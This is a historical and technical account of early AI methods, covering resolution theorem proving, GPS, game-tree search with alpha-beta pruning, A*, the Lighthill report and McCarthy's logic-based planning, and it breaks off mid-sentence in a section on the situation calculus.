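Most first-order provers of the 1960s worked by refutation. They assumed that the goal was false and looked for a contradiction. They first put the axioms and the negated goal into a standard form. They replaced each "there exists" with a function, so "for every x there exists a y who is the mother of x" became "for every x, m(x) is the mother of x". They then converted the resulting statements into a set of clauses. A clause is a list of simple statements or negated simple statements, called literals, joined by "or". All the clauses are assumed to be true at once, for all values of their variables.

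The program then replaces the variables with terms that contain no variables, such as a, f(a) and f(f(a)), which it builds from a constant a and a function f. It can then apply methods for propositional logic to the resulting clauses. Herbrand had proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, some finite collection of the clauses produced this way is also contradictory. So the program can make some substitutions, test the result, and make more if it finds no contradiction.

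Gilmore (1960), in *A Proof Method for Quantification Theory*, described a program of this kind for the IBM 704. It could decide every syllogism, and it proved moderately complicated sentences in up to two minutes. But it ran for 21 minutes without result on a formula that, once negated, comes to just three clauses:

- F(x, y)
- not F(y, z) or not F(z, z) or G(x, y)
- not F(y, z) or not F(z, z) or not G(x, z) or not G(z, z)

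Here z is short for f(x, y). Gilmore's program tested for contradiction by choosing one literal from each clause in every possible way, much as one multiplies out brackets in algebra. One substitution gives 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 choices, and n substitutions give 12^n, minus any that cancel. For seven substitutions that is about 36 million. The 704 got only as far as seven in its 21 minutes, and the contradiction appears only with the twenty-fifth.

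Davis and Putnam (1960), in *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, refuted the same formula by hand in under half an hour. They left the clauses as they were and simplified them by three rules:

- One-literal rule. If p is a clause by itself, p has to be true. Delete every clause that contains p, and delete "not p" from all the others. If "not p" is also a clause by itself, the set is contradictory.
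- Affirmative-negative rule. If p never occurs negated, or occurs only negated, delete every clause that contains it.
- Elimination rule. Combine each clause that contains p with each clause that contains "not p", leaving out p and "not p" themselves. The combined clauses replace the old ones.

The clauses "p or q or not r", "p or not q", "not p" and "r" can be shown to be contradictory without multiplying anything out. Since "not p" stands alone, p drops out of the first two clauses, leaving "q or not r" and "not q". Since "r" stands alone, "not r" drops out too, which leaves the contradiction "q" and "not q".

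Davis and Putnam pointed out that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of letters, but a single step can be enormous. If ten clauses contain p and ten contain "not p", the elimination rule may replace these 20 clauses with 100. When George Logemann and Donald Loveland programmed the procedure at New York University, the rule used too much memory. *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (Davis, Logemann and Loveland, 1962) describes a modified program that splits the problem instead. It tests the clauses once with p true and once with p false, and the set is contradictory only if both tests end in contradiction. The machine could work on one case and keep the other on magnetic tape.

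This program tested for contradictions very efficiently but proved nothing very interesting. Davis later said that he and Putnam had been rather naive to think testing was the main obstacle. The real difficulty was choosing the substitutions. In Gilmore's example, seven of the 25 substitutions (numbers 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 19 and 25) are enough to produce the contradiction. The procedure generates the other 18 only because it runs through all the terms in a fixed order.

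### Unification and resolution

The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz found a way round this in 1960. A contradiction needs a pair of opposite literals, such as F(a) and "not F(a)", so a program can leave the variables open and look for substitutions that produce such a pair, instead of trying terms blindly. Davis credits most later progress to this insight. But Prawitz's own procedure still multiplied everything out, which made it impractical for all but the simplest problems. In 1963 Davis proposed combining the idea with the Davis-Putnam rules, and a program at Bell Laboratories did so.

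The version that lasted came from Robinson (1965), in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*. J. A. Robinson, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago and at Rice University, reduced the whole of first-order proof to one rule of inference. It depends on a matching procedure called unification, which works like this:

1. Compare two expressions from left to right and stop at the first place where they differ.
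2. If one of the two differing parts is a variable that does not occur in the other part, replace that variable with the other part throughout both expressions. Then start again.
3. If neither part is a variable, or if the variable does occur in the other part, give up. No substitution makes the expressions equal.

Beeson gives the example of f(x, g(x)) and f(g(c), z). The first difference is between x and g(c). Replacing x with g(c) turns the first expression into f(g(c), g(g(c))), which differs from the second only in having g(g(c)) in place of z. Replacing z with g(g(c)) makes the two identical.

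Unification checks whether a variable occurs inside its own replacement, which the 1956 Logic Theorist did not do. It also solves the 1963 version's problem with letters left open, since each replacement applies everywhere and stays in force. Robinson proved that any other substitution that makes the two expressions equal is a special case of the one this procedure finds, so unification commits the program to nothing unnecessary.

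Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a literal and the other a negated literal, and unifies the two statements. It then joins what is left of both clauses. (Before this, the program renames variables so that the clauses share none.) Suppose the axioms are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human, and the goal is that Socrates is mortal. With the goal negated, the clauses are:

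1. not Human(x) or Mortal(x)
2. Human(Socrates)
3. not Mortal(Socrates)

The refutation takes two resolutions:

4. not Human(Socrates). Clauses 1 and 3 contain Mortal(x) and "not Mortal(Socrates)". Unification replaces x with Socrates, the two literals cancel, and this is what remains of clause 1.
5. The empty clause. Clauses 2 and 4 are exact opposites, so nothing remains.

A clause is true when at least one of its literals is true, so a clause with no literals cannot be true. The three original clauses therefore cannot all be true. Since we assume the axioms are true, the negated conclusion must be false, so Socrates is mortal.

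Robinson proved that this rule is complete. Repeated resolution produces the empty clause from every contradictory set of clauses, and from no others. He called the rule "machine-oriented" because a single application can be too complicated for a person to check at a glance. In one of his examples, resolution takes a single step to find a contradiction between two clauses with nested functions. The earlier programs would have had to reach a level of substitutions with more than 10^60 terms. Resolution also makes Gilmore's formula easy. Its first clause is F(x, y) for any x and y, so four resolutions with it remove the four "not F" literals. This leaves "G(x, y)" and "not G(x, z) or not G(z, z)", and two more resolutions give the empty clause.

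### Thousands of useless clauses

Completeness guarantees that resolution will eventually find a proof if one exists. The simplest method is to resolve every pair of clauses, add the results, and repeat, which Robinson called "very inefficient". According to Davis, plain resolution could easily produce many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof.

A small addition to the Socrates example shows how this happens. Suppose the program also knows that a human's mother is human:

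not Human(x) or Human(m(x))

This fact is irrelevant to the goal, but from it the program can derive that Socrates' mother is human, that her mother is human, and so on, and that all of them are mortal. The program also derives general clauses, such as that the grandmother of any human is human. The first round of resolutions gives five new clauses and the second gives nine, one of which is the empty clause. The proof uses two of these fourteen. If the goal had been that Plato is mortal, with no information about Plato, the program would have gone on deriving facts about Socrates' ancestors forever.

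Robinson suggested ways to delete clauses. A program can drop a clause if another covers it, as "Mortal(x)" would cover "Mortal(Socrates)". It can also drop a clause containing a literal that cannot be resolved with any other, since that literal can never cancel. Deletion leaves fewer clauses, but the program also needs a way to choose which pairs to resolve.

Lawrence Wos and his colleagues at Argonne published two strategies for this in 1964 and 1965. One of them, unit preference, favours resolutions in which one of the clauses has a single literal. The program is searching for a clause with no literals. Resolving two three-literal clauses normally leaves a clause of four literals, but resolving a single literal with a three-literal clause leaves only two. The strategy doesn't help much in the Socrates example, because Human(m(Socrates)) and the clauses for all the later ancestors are single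 literals as well.

The set-of-support strategy works better there. The user marks some clauses, typically those from the negated goal, and the program never resolves two unmarked clauses with each other. Every clause it derives is also marked. With only "not Mortal(Socrates)" marked, the program derives "not Human(Socrates)" and then the empty clause, without deriving any clauses about mothers. With only "not Mortal(Plato)" marked, it derives "not Human(Plato)", finds nothing to resolve that with, and stops. The strategy remains complete as long as the unmarked clauses are jointly consistent, as axioms normally are.

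In effect, set of support makes resolution work backward from the goal, as the Logic Theorist had done. Wang had been right that a general method could beat a collection of heuristics, but in first-order logic the general method needed guidance too. The strategies helped but did not stop the explosion in the number of clauses, because clauses that descend from the goal also multiply when there are many axioms to combine them with. Researchers soon applied resolution outside mathematics. Green (1969), in *The Application of Theorem Proving to Question-Answering Systems*, used it for reasoning in a question-answering program.

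### From finding proofs to checking them

The satisfiability (SAT) solvers that engineers now use to check circuit designs and software descend from the 1962 splitting procedure. A solver picks a letter, tries a value for it, and applies the one-literal rule until it meets a contradiction or has nothing left to do. In lecture slides that trace these solvers back to Davis and Putnam, Manolios lists the main later additions, including better ways to choose the letter, "learning" and "backjumping". When a choice leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies the earlier choices responsible and adds a new clause that rules out that combination. It then jumps back past the choices that played no part. The solver derives the new clause by a limited use of resolution, the operation that overfilled the memory in the early 1960s.

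First-order provers had less success. Their best-known result came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP, written at Argonne, proved the Robbins conjecture, that three short equations are enough to define a Boolean algebra. The run took eight days, and the proof is fifteen lines long. In 2003 Beeson estimated that computers had found the first proof of fewer than 100 theorems, and that their mathematical level was about that of a first-year university student.

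Wang had expected machines to help mathematicians sooner by filling in and checking outlines of proofs than by proving new theorems. Checking is far easier than proving because the checker only tests whether a rule permits each step. It needs no search tree and always finishes. Lean, a widely used modern system, is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a small core program can test every step. At first, people had to write such proofs largely by hand, which was slow because published proofs leave out much that a checker needs.

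Machine learning has since taken over much of the search. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI's models had found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean followed the next day. The models had no handwritten rules for where to look for a proof, and people cannot tell from their connection strengths why they looked where they did. This does not affect the proof's correctness, because Lean checks each step by explicit rules, whatever its source. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the theorem they had in mind, because Lean can only check the proof against the formal statement.

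## Problem solving and game playing by search

The Logic Theorist and the resolution programs could only prove theorems. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which separated the search method from knowledge of any particular subject. They wanted the same method to work on logic, puzzles and anything else a person could describe in the right form.

### Reducing differences

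GPS deals with objects and operators. An object is a situation, such as a formula or an arrangement of pieces, and an operator turns one object into another. To choose an operator, GPS compares the object it has with the object it is supposed to reach and lists the differences. It then consults a table that links each kind of difference to the operators that can reduce it. Newell and Simon called this approach means-ends analysis. It uses three types of goal:

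- Transform A into B. If the two are the same, stop. Otherwise reduce the most important difference, and then transform the result into B.
- Reduce a difference between A and B. Pick an operator from the table and apply it to A.
- Apply an operator to A. If A meets the operator's conditions, produce the result. If not, first transform A into something that does.

Each type of goal can create the others, so GPS builds a tree of goals and subgoals much as the Logic Theorist did.

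*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) illustrates this with a puzzle. Three men called Large, Medium and Small weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds. They want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. The only operator is sailing the boat across with somebody in it, and its main condition is that the boat must be on the same bank as its passengers. When there is a choice of passengers, the rule of thumb is to get as many men as possible onto the far bank, and then as much weight as possible.

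1. All three men are on the wrong bank. Medium and Small are the largest group that the boat can carry, so they cross.
2. Large is still on the wrong bank. He could sail across, but the boat is on the far side. The boat's position is now the difference to reduce, and Small brings it back because he is the lighter of the two men there.
3. Large crosses.
4. Small is on the wrong bank and the boat is on the far side again. Medium, who is lighter than Large, brings it back.
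5. Medium and Small cross together.

Both return trips take a man away from the far bank, where he has to end up. A program that accepted only moves that put more men on the far bank would get stuck after the first crossing. Means-ends analysis gets past this point because it treats the boat's return as a subgoal. But three men and a boat can be arranged on two banks in only 16 ways, so trying every possibility would also have worked.

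*General Problem Solver*, an online summary, reproduces part of a run in which GPS turns the logic formula "R and (not P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". GPS first swaps the two halves. It then has to turn "not P implies Q" into "Q or P", which has a different connective. It tries a rule that exchanges "or" for "and", but the formula contains neither, so GPS would first have to change the connective. It rejects this subgoal as "no easier than" the one it started from. Next it tries the rule for "implies", which gives "P or Q", and one more swap finishes the problem at the sixteenth goal.

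This test for easier subgoals keeps GPS from looping. It depends on a ranking of the differences by difficulty, which a person had to supply, and a good ranking can eliminate most of the search. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. If the largest disk ranks as the most difficult, GPS starts with the goal of moving it. That requires all the smaller disks to be on the spare peg, which requires moving the next largest there, and so on down to the smallest, which is free to move. With this ranking, the program makes no wrong moves. If the smallest disk ranks first instead, the program begins by moving it to its final peg, where it blocks all the others.

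### How much a person had to prepare

According to Newell's (1963) *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, the program's general core took up about 4,700 words of memory, a separate part for logic took another 2,100, and a part for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle took 900. In this puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The core contained nothing about either subject, so programmers had to write the routines that compared two objects, the list of operators, and the table of connections between differences and operators. Newell's instructions for adding a new kind of problem have some twenty headings. The river puzzle also needed its own routine for moving people, because the format that suited rules of logic did not suit boat trips.

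Memory was also limited. The program had about 16,000 words left as working space, and each goal took 100 to 150 of them, so it could hold little more than a hundred goals before it had to move some to slower storage.

Later work made the program more general. Ernst and Newell (1969), in *GPS*, tried it on eleven kinds of task:

- missionaries and cannibals, and a similar river crossing by a father and two sons
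- the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three coins, and measuring out water with two jugs
- a monkey that has to move a box to reach some bananas
- symbolic integration and proofs in first-order logic
- parsing simple sentences and continuing a series of letters
- the bridges of Königsberg, where the task is to cross all seven bridges exactly once

Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that the last of these has no solution. GPS solved problems of the other ten kinds, a wide range for one program, though the individual problems were small. For each task, a person still had to define the objects and operators, decide which differences mattered and rank them.

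VanLehn divides problem solving into understanding a problem and searching for its solution, and GPS only searched. He gave the puzzle about the three men to a man of sixty, who answered at once that it would take two trips, since the men together weighed 400 pounds and the boat held 200. When VanLehn asked how the boat got back, the man suggested a system of ropes. The man had treated the puzzle as arithmetic, and he changed his mind only when he heard that somebody had to row. GPS never received puzzles in words, so it could not misunderstand them in this way.

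### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In a game, the opponent chooses every second move. Claude Shannon described the usual method for handling this, called minimax, for chess in 1950. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and works backwards. A position gets the score of its best continuation if it is the machine's turn, and of the continuation that is worst for the machine if it is the opponent's.

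Suppose the machine has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each:

| Machine's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +2, +7 | +2 |
| B | +1, +9, +3 | +1 |
| C | +6, −3, +5 | −3 |

The highest score in the table is +9, but the opponent would not allow it. The machine should play A, which guarantees at least +2.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +2. The first reply to B gives +1, so B can't be worth more than +1, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C gives +6, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives −3, and the program skips the third. It scores six of the nine positions. If it took the moves in the order C, B, A, it would have to score all nine.

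The saving therefore depends on the order of the moves. In the ideal order, a search to an even depth d with b moves at each turn needs only

2 × b^(d/2) − 1

end positions instead of b^d. The exponent is halved because the program has to consider all the moves of only one side at a time. To show that its chosen move is good, it needs one good answer to every reply. To show that another move is no better, it needs just one strong reply, together with every answer to that reply.

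*Some studies in machine learning using the game of checkers*, a student report by Gabel, puts the average number of legal moves in chess at 35. A program that looks four moves ahead, counting each side's turn as a move, therefore reaches 35^4 = 1,500,625 end positions. At best, pruning reduces this to 2,449, or about 2 × 35^2, less than a six-hundredth as many. This lets a program look almost twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. No program gets the full benefit, because it would have to examine the best move first every time, which requires already knowing the best moves.

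Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reports an average of about 6 branches at each position in checkers, once forced captures are taken into account. Pruning alone reduced the effective number in Samuel's program to about 4. Adding a shallow preliminary search to put promising moves first reduced it to 2.6, close to the ideal of about 2.4, the square root of 6. Over ten moves, the reduction from 6 to 2.6 cuts the number of positions from 60 million to about 14,000.

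Samuel pointed out that alpha-beta pruning, often called a heuristic, is "not a heuristic at all", because it never changes minimax's answer. He also used riskier methods that discarded moves that merely looked bad, which saves more work but can discard the best move.

### What Samuel's program learned

Samuel chose checkers because its rules are simpler than those of chess, so he could concentrate on machine learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) gives the first full account of his program. It ran on an IBM 704 and usually took about 30 seconds per move. It searched at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending, because a count of the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading.

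The program scored a position by measuring several features, such as the advantage in pieces and the number of squares a side could move to. It multiplied each measurement by a coefficient for its importance and added the results. A king counted one and a half times as much as an ordinary piece, so the program would trade three pieces for two kings if that improved its position.

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games together with the scores its searches had given them. If a three-move search ended at a position whose stored score came from an earlier three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could store the new score too and build on it in later games.

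With two kings against one, almost every position is a win, so once the program had stored enough of them, every move led to a winning position and nothing made it finish the game. Samuel solved this by reducing a score slightly for every move between the current position and the position the score came from. The program then chose a quick win over a slow one, and a slow defeat over a quick one. Several of his early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked this way of directing the program toward a win.

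The other kind of learning, which Samuel called generalization, adjusted the coefficients. The program compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from there. It treated the look-ahead score as more reliable and changed the coefficients to bring the immediate score closer to it, so it could improve by playing against itself. Samuel fixed the sign of the term for pieces in advance, because with the opposite sign the program would have learned to lose.

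Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after 8 or 10 hours of play, though he described himself as "not a very good checker player". Rote learning improved the program slowly but steadily, mostly in openings and endings. Generalization worked faster and made it surprisingly good in the middle of the game, but soon reached a plateau because the program could only reweight the features on Samuel's list. A weighted sum cannot express that one feature is valuable only when another is present, so by 1967 he had replaced it with tables that gave a value to each combination of features. People still supplied the features, and he reported no progress on getting the program to invent new ones. The world's best players could not help much either, since they were "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words".

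In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, played the program by mail and won all four games. The program drew one hurried game with him in person.

### Mac Hack

Chess has more moves to consider than checkers, and its positions are harder to score. Between 1959 and 1962, Alan Kotok and other students at MIT, with McCarthy's advice, wrote a chess program that used alpha-beta pruning. But Richard Greenblatt, an experienced player, thought it played very badly, according to the Computer History Museum. His own MIT program, Mac Hack, contained much more chess knowledge, including rules for picking plausible moves.

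If a program uses such rules to keep only ten of the 35 moves at each turn, it has 10,000 end positions to consider at a depth of four instead of 1.5 million, even before pruning. But if a winning sacrifice looks like a blunder and the rules exclude it, the program will never find it.

In 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play in chess tournaments against people, and it played at about the level of an ordinary club player. It also beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI who was not a strong player. Its results showed that a program could play decent amateur chess, but they had little bearing on Dreyfus's broader argument, which was about whether human thought works by rules at all.

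### Shortest paths and A*

Finding a route involves no opponent, but the length of the solution matters. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published the standard method, A* (pronounced "A star"), in 1968. They developed it at the Stanford Research Institute for a mobile robot called Shakey. For each place n that the search has reached, the program calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program always continues from the place with the lowest f, and it stops when that place is the destination.

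Suppose there are two routes from home to a station. One goes 2 km to a park and then 5 km to the station. The other goes 4 km to a bridge and then 2 km to the station. In a straight line, the station is 3 km from the park and 2 km from the bridge. The program gives the park a value of 2 + 3 = 5 and the bridge 4 + 2 = 6, so it looks beyond the park first and finds a route of 7 km. The bridge's value of 6 is less than 7, so the program then continues from the bridge and finds the shortest route, which is 6 km.

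A* is certain to find a shortest path if h never overestimates the remaining distance (and, on an infinite map, if no step can be arbitrarily short). Straight-line distance meets this condition for roads. If the estimate for the bridge had been 5 km, its value would have been 9, and the program would have stopped with the 7 km route. This can't happen when estimates are never too high, because until a shortest path is finished, some place on it is waiting with a value no greater than that path's length, and the program will pick that place before accepting a longer path.

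A* therefore combines a rule of thumb with a guarantee about the answer, which the Logic Theorist's heuristics did not have. The guarantee does not limit how much searching the program does. With h set to zero everywhere, the condition still holds, but the program searches outwards in every direction. Good estimates are easy to get for roads, and route-finding software still commonly uses A*. Nobody had a comparable way to estimate how many steps remained in the proof of a theorem.

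### Why faster machines helped slowly

In chess, each further move of look-ahead multiplies the work by 35, or by about 6 with perfect pruning. A machine a thousand times faster can look about two moves further ahead without pruning and almost four with perfect pruning. If computers double in speed every two years, it takes about five years to gain one extra move of look-ahead, even with perfect pruning.

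This slow progress was eventually enough for chess. According to the Computer History Museum, programs that looked six to eight moves ahead easily beat those that looked only four ahead, and fast programs overtook slower ones with more built-in chess knowledge. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used mostly the same software techniques as programs from twenty years earlier, but on much faster hardware with many specialised processors. In other games, the gains from deeper search ran out sooner. In the early 1990s, the developers of the checkers program Chinook found that searching deeper hardly improved its play and that it needed better knowledge instead. They had seen the champion Marion Tinsley correctly judge positions whose solutions lay more than 60 moves ahead. In Go, which has about 280 legal moves per turn by Gabel's figures, looking four moves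 ahead leads to more than six billion positions.

In 1971 Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* gave researchers a strong reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the explosion altogether. The class of problems called NP contains all the yes-or-no problems for which a machine can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Cook showed that every problem in NP can be quickly translated into the question of whether some assignment of true and false makes a given propositional formula true, which is the problem that the procedures of Davis and his colleagues had attacked in the early 1960s. A method that always solved this problem quickly would therefore solve everything in NP quickly.

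In 1972 Richard Karp showed that a list of practical problems are NP-complete, including scheduling jobs, colouring maps and finding a round trip that visits every point of a network once. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. People had spent years looking for good methods for many of these problems separately, without success.

Cook and Karp showed that the difficulty was probably not due to flaws in particular programs, though they did not prove that no fast method exists. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so a program may still quickly solve the cases that people care about. SAT solvers, for example, often handle formulas from circuit designs with many thousands of variables by exploiting the formulas' structure.

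### The Lighthill report

The British Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and published his report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, in 1973. Lighthill was disappointed with most of what he found, and thought a general cause was that researchers had failed to appreciate the combinatorial explosion. Methods that worked on small examples broke down on larger ones, and the programs that did well owed their success to knowledge about a narrow subject that people had put into them. He divided the field into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and the building of robots as a bridge between the two. He saw merit in the first two areas but little in the third.

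In a review of Lighthill's report, McCarthy objected that its categories left out what he considered the actual subject of AI, which was the study of problem solving itself, whether or not it had an immediate application or resembled anything in a brain. On this view, a program that solves toy puzzles can be worthwhile because people learn about the method from it.

Lighthill's technical point was largely correct. GPS had solved small problems with considerable human preparation, and nobody had shown that its method would work on larger ones. But researchers already knew about the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy and his co-authors had dismissed exhaustive search as inefficient in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, and alpha-beta pruning and A* were both attempts to reduce the amount of searching. Lighthill was also too ready to treat reliance on specialised knowledge as a sign of failure, since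 some of the most useful programs of the next decade relied on it. Support for AI research in Britain shrank after his report.

### Learned scores and search today

Game programs still search, but most no longer use hand-written scoring. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning. Its search concentrated on the moves that these networks rated highly. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still uses a form of alpha-beta search, and since 2020 it has scored positions with a neural network. Samuel's program in the 1950s also combined search with a learned score, but the neural networks also learn which features to measure.

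A program that scores positions well enough can do without much of the search. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that played fast online chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. It learned from millions of positions that Stockfish had scored by searching.

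## Facts and actions written in logic

GPS needed new routines for every new kind of problem. McCarthy wanted a program that people could improve just by telling it things. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1958), presented at a symposium in Teddington, near London, proposed such a program, the Advice Taker. McCarthy had not yet started programming it.

### The Advice Taker

The Logic Theorist worked on formulas, but its rules of thumb were part of its code, so changing them meant reprogramming it. McCarthy planned to write the rules of thumb as sentences in the same formal language as the facts. He pointed out that people program computers mainly with instructions, but teach each other mainly by describing a situation and adding a few words about what they want. Instructions run faster and require no previously stored knowledge. But a program can combine a new fact with all those it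 already has, and people can add facts in almost any order without knowing much about the program's current state.

McCarthy also thought that a program had to be capable of being told something before it could learn it from experience. Samuel's checkers program, for example, could not have discovered an abstract principle of play because it had no way to represent one. McCarthy planned for the Advice Taker to be told things first and to learn from experience later. He accordingly defined a program with common sense as one that automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and the facts it already has.

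His example was a trip to the airport. The traveller, "I", is sitting at a desk at home, and the car is at home too. The specific premises are:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county)
- walkable(home), drivable(county)
- want(at(I, airport))

The general premises include a rule that "at" is transitive, so that if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. Another rule allows walking between any two places within a walkable area. The rule for driving is similar, but it also requires the car to be at the starting point and the traveller to be at the car. The remaining premises deal with plans. They allow the program to join two actions if the first brings about what the second requires, and they tell it to carry out the first step of a plan that leads to something it wants. There are sixteen premises in all, and the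 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. From the desk, I can walk to the car, because both are at home and home is walkable.
2. From the car, I can drive from home to the airport, because both are in the county, the county is drivable and the car is at home.
3. Walking to the car brings about at(I, car), and driving to the airport brings about at(I, airport).
4. The two actions together therefore lead from at(I, desk) to at(I, airport).
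5. do(go(desk, car, walking))

The last line is a command, which the program obeys.

The deduction routine was to be simple, and at first it would just write down every one-step consequence of its premises. McCarthy expected any intelligence to lie in the procedures that chose the premises, since applying the routine to everything in memory would take too long. He proposed to file facts under the things they were about. The program would begin with want(at(I, airport)) and look for facts filed under that exact goal. Finding none, it would look under the more general goal of getting somewhere, where it would find the rules about walking and driving, and then under wanting things in general, where it would find the rules about plans. To connect the desk with the airport, it would work upwards from each until it reached a place that contained both, in this case the county.

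### Bar-Hillel's objections

The Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that the proposal belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which a colleague had recently suggested founding.

One of his complaints was that "at" is not transitive if it means "right next to". If it were, a chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy easily answered this by saying that he had meant the relation between a place and a larger place that contains it, and that the word was only a label.

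Bar-Hillel also denied that the conclusion followed, since a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might cancel the flight. McCarthy answered that the logic was meant to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. This is correct, but the difficulty then lies in the last premise, under which the program should begin any plan that would work. If the program also had premises about calling a taxi, it would conclude that it should both walk to the car and phone for a taxi, because it has no way to compare plans.

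The example also left out time. Whether driving is a good idea depends on when the flight leaves, how far away the airport is and how fast the car goes. Bar-Hillel thought a sound argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex. McCarthy agreed that practical problems needed a more complex model, but he thought the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the simple one and that solving them there would make the rest easy to add.

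Bar-Hillel thought the decisive question was how a machine with millions of stored facts would pick out the few it needed. He did not believe that any program could divide "all facts in the universe" into relevant and irrelevant ones for a given problem. McCarthy hardly addressed this in his printed reply, and instead explained why he had assumed that the sixteen premises would be in memory. He had not wanted to cheat by storing ready-made facts such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". People clearly don't remember a separate sentence like this for every pair of places they know, since even a hundred places make 4,950 pairs. This is a good reason to use general rules, but they make it harder to select what is relevant, because each rule might apply to almost anything.

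Oliver Selfridge, another participant, defended McCarthy on different grounds. He said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and that the test of a program was whether it worked.

### Situations

The airport example also leaves out time. Once the traveller has walked to the car, at(I, car) is true, but at(I, desk) is still in the list of premises. Neither sentence includes a time, so the program can't express that at(I, desk) used to be true and at(I, car) is true now.

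McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, filled this gap with what became known as the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe one completely, but a program can store some facts about it. A fact that can change is written with an extra argument, the situation in which it holds, so at(I, desk, s) means that I am at the desk in situation s. McCarthy and Hayes called such facts fluents. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s. The same notation covers situations that never occur, such as the one that would arise if Mr. Smith sold his car for $250. Planning requires this, because a planner has to consider actions that it will end up rejecting.

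Here is a small example with toy blocks, leaving out who moves them. Blocks A, B and C stand on a table in situation S0, with nothing on top of them. For any two different blocks x and y, one rule describes what happens when somebody puts x on y:

If clear(x, s) and clear(y, s), then on(x, y, result(put(x, y), s)).

Since A and B are clear in S0, it follows that on(A, B, result(put(A, B), S0)). This means that A is on B in the situation that results from putting A on B in S0.

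McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into representing the world so that the solution to a problem follows from the stored facts, and finding that solution. They dealt only with the first part. They illustrated it with an imaginary "Missouri program", whose motto was "Show me". A person would give the program a proof that it should do something, and it would check the proof and act, without looking for plans itself. The division was sensible, but it again postponed Bar-Hillel's main question.

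### Plans as proofs

Cordell Green at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had a resolution prover, QA3, that could do the searching. His *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969) showed how to get a plan out of a proof. The user asks whether the goal holds in some situation. A bare "yes" would be useless, so Green attached an extra literal, ANSWER(s), to the negated goal. Whenever the proof replaces s with something more specific, s changes in the ANSWER literal too.

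Suppose an object is at place b in situation S1, and the goal is to get it to d. The program has two rules: pushing the object from b takes it to c, and pushing it from c takes it to d.

1. not at(object, d, s), or ANSWER(s). This is the negated goal with the answer attached.
2. not at(object, c, s), or ANSWER(push(c, d, s)). This comes from line 1 and the second rule.
3. not at(object, b, s), or ANSWER(push(c, d, push(b, c, s))). This comes from line 2 and the first rule.
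4. ANSWER(push(c, d, push(b, c, S1))). This comes from line 3 and the fact that the object starts at b.

The plan reads from the inside out: push the object from b to c, then from c to d. The proof produced the last action first because it ran backward from the goal.

QA3 solved other problems in the same way. It found how a monkey could reach bananas by moving a box under them and climbing on it. From axioms about LISP, it wrote a small program that puts a pair of numbers in order. It could also produce plans that included a test, such as "do i, and then do j if you are at b and k otherwise".

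Success depended a good deal on how a person had written the axioms. Several people tried to describe the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to QA3, and many of their versions led to no solution. With one good version of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disk puzzle easily, generating 98 clauses and keeping 25, of which the proof used 13. The four-disk puzzle could be much harder. Green's users had to choose their facts with the prover's search in mind, which somewhat weakens McCarthy's idea that people could instruct a program with little knowledge of how it worked.

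### Two hundred statements

In the pushing example, each action needs only the fact that the previous action produced, but most plans include actions that need other facts too. Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious plan is to put B on C and then A on B.

Let S1 be the situation after the first move. The rule for putting blocks on each other gives on(B, C, S1). The second move requires A and B to be clear in S1. The program knows that they were clear in S0, but it has no sentence from which it could deduce that they still are. It therefore cannot show that the second move is possible. It needs two more rules:

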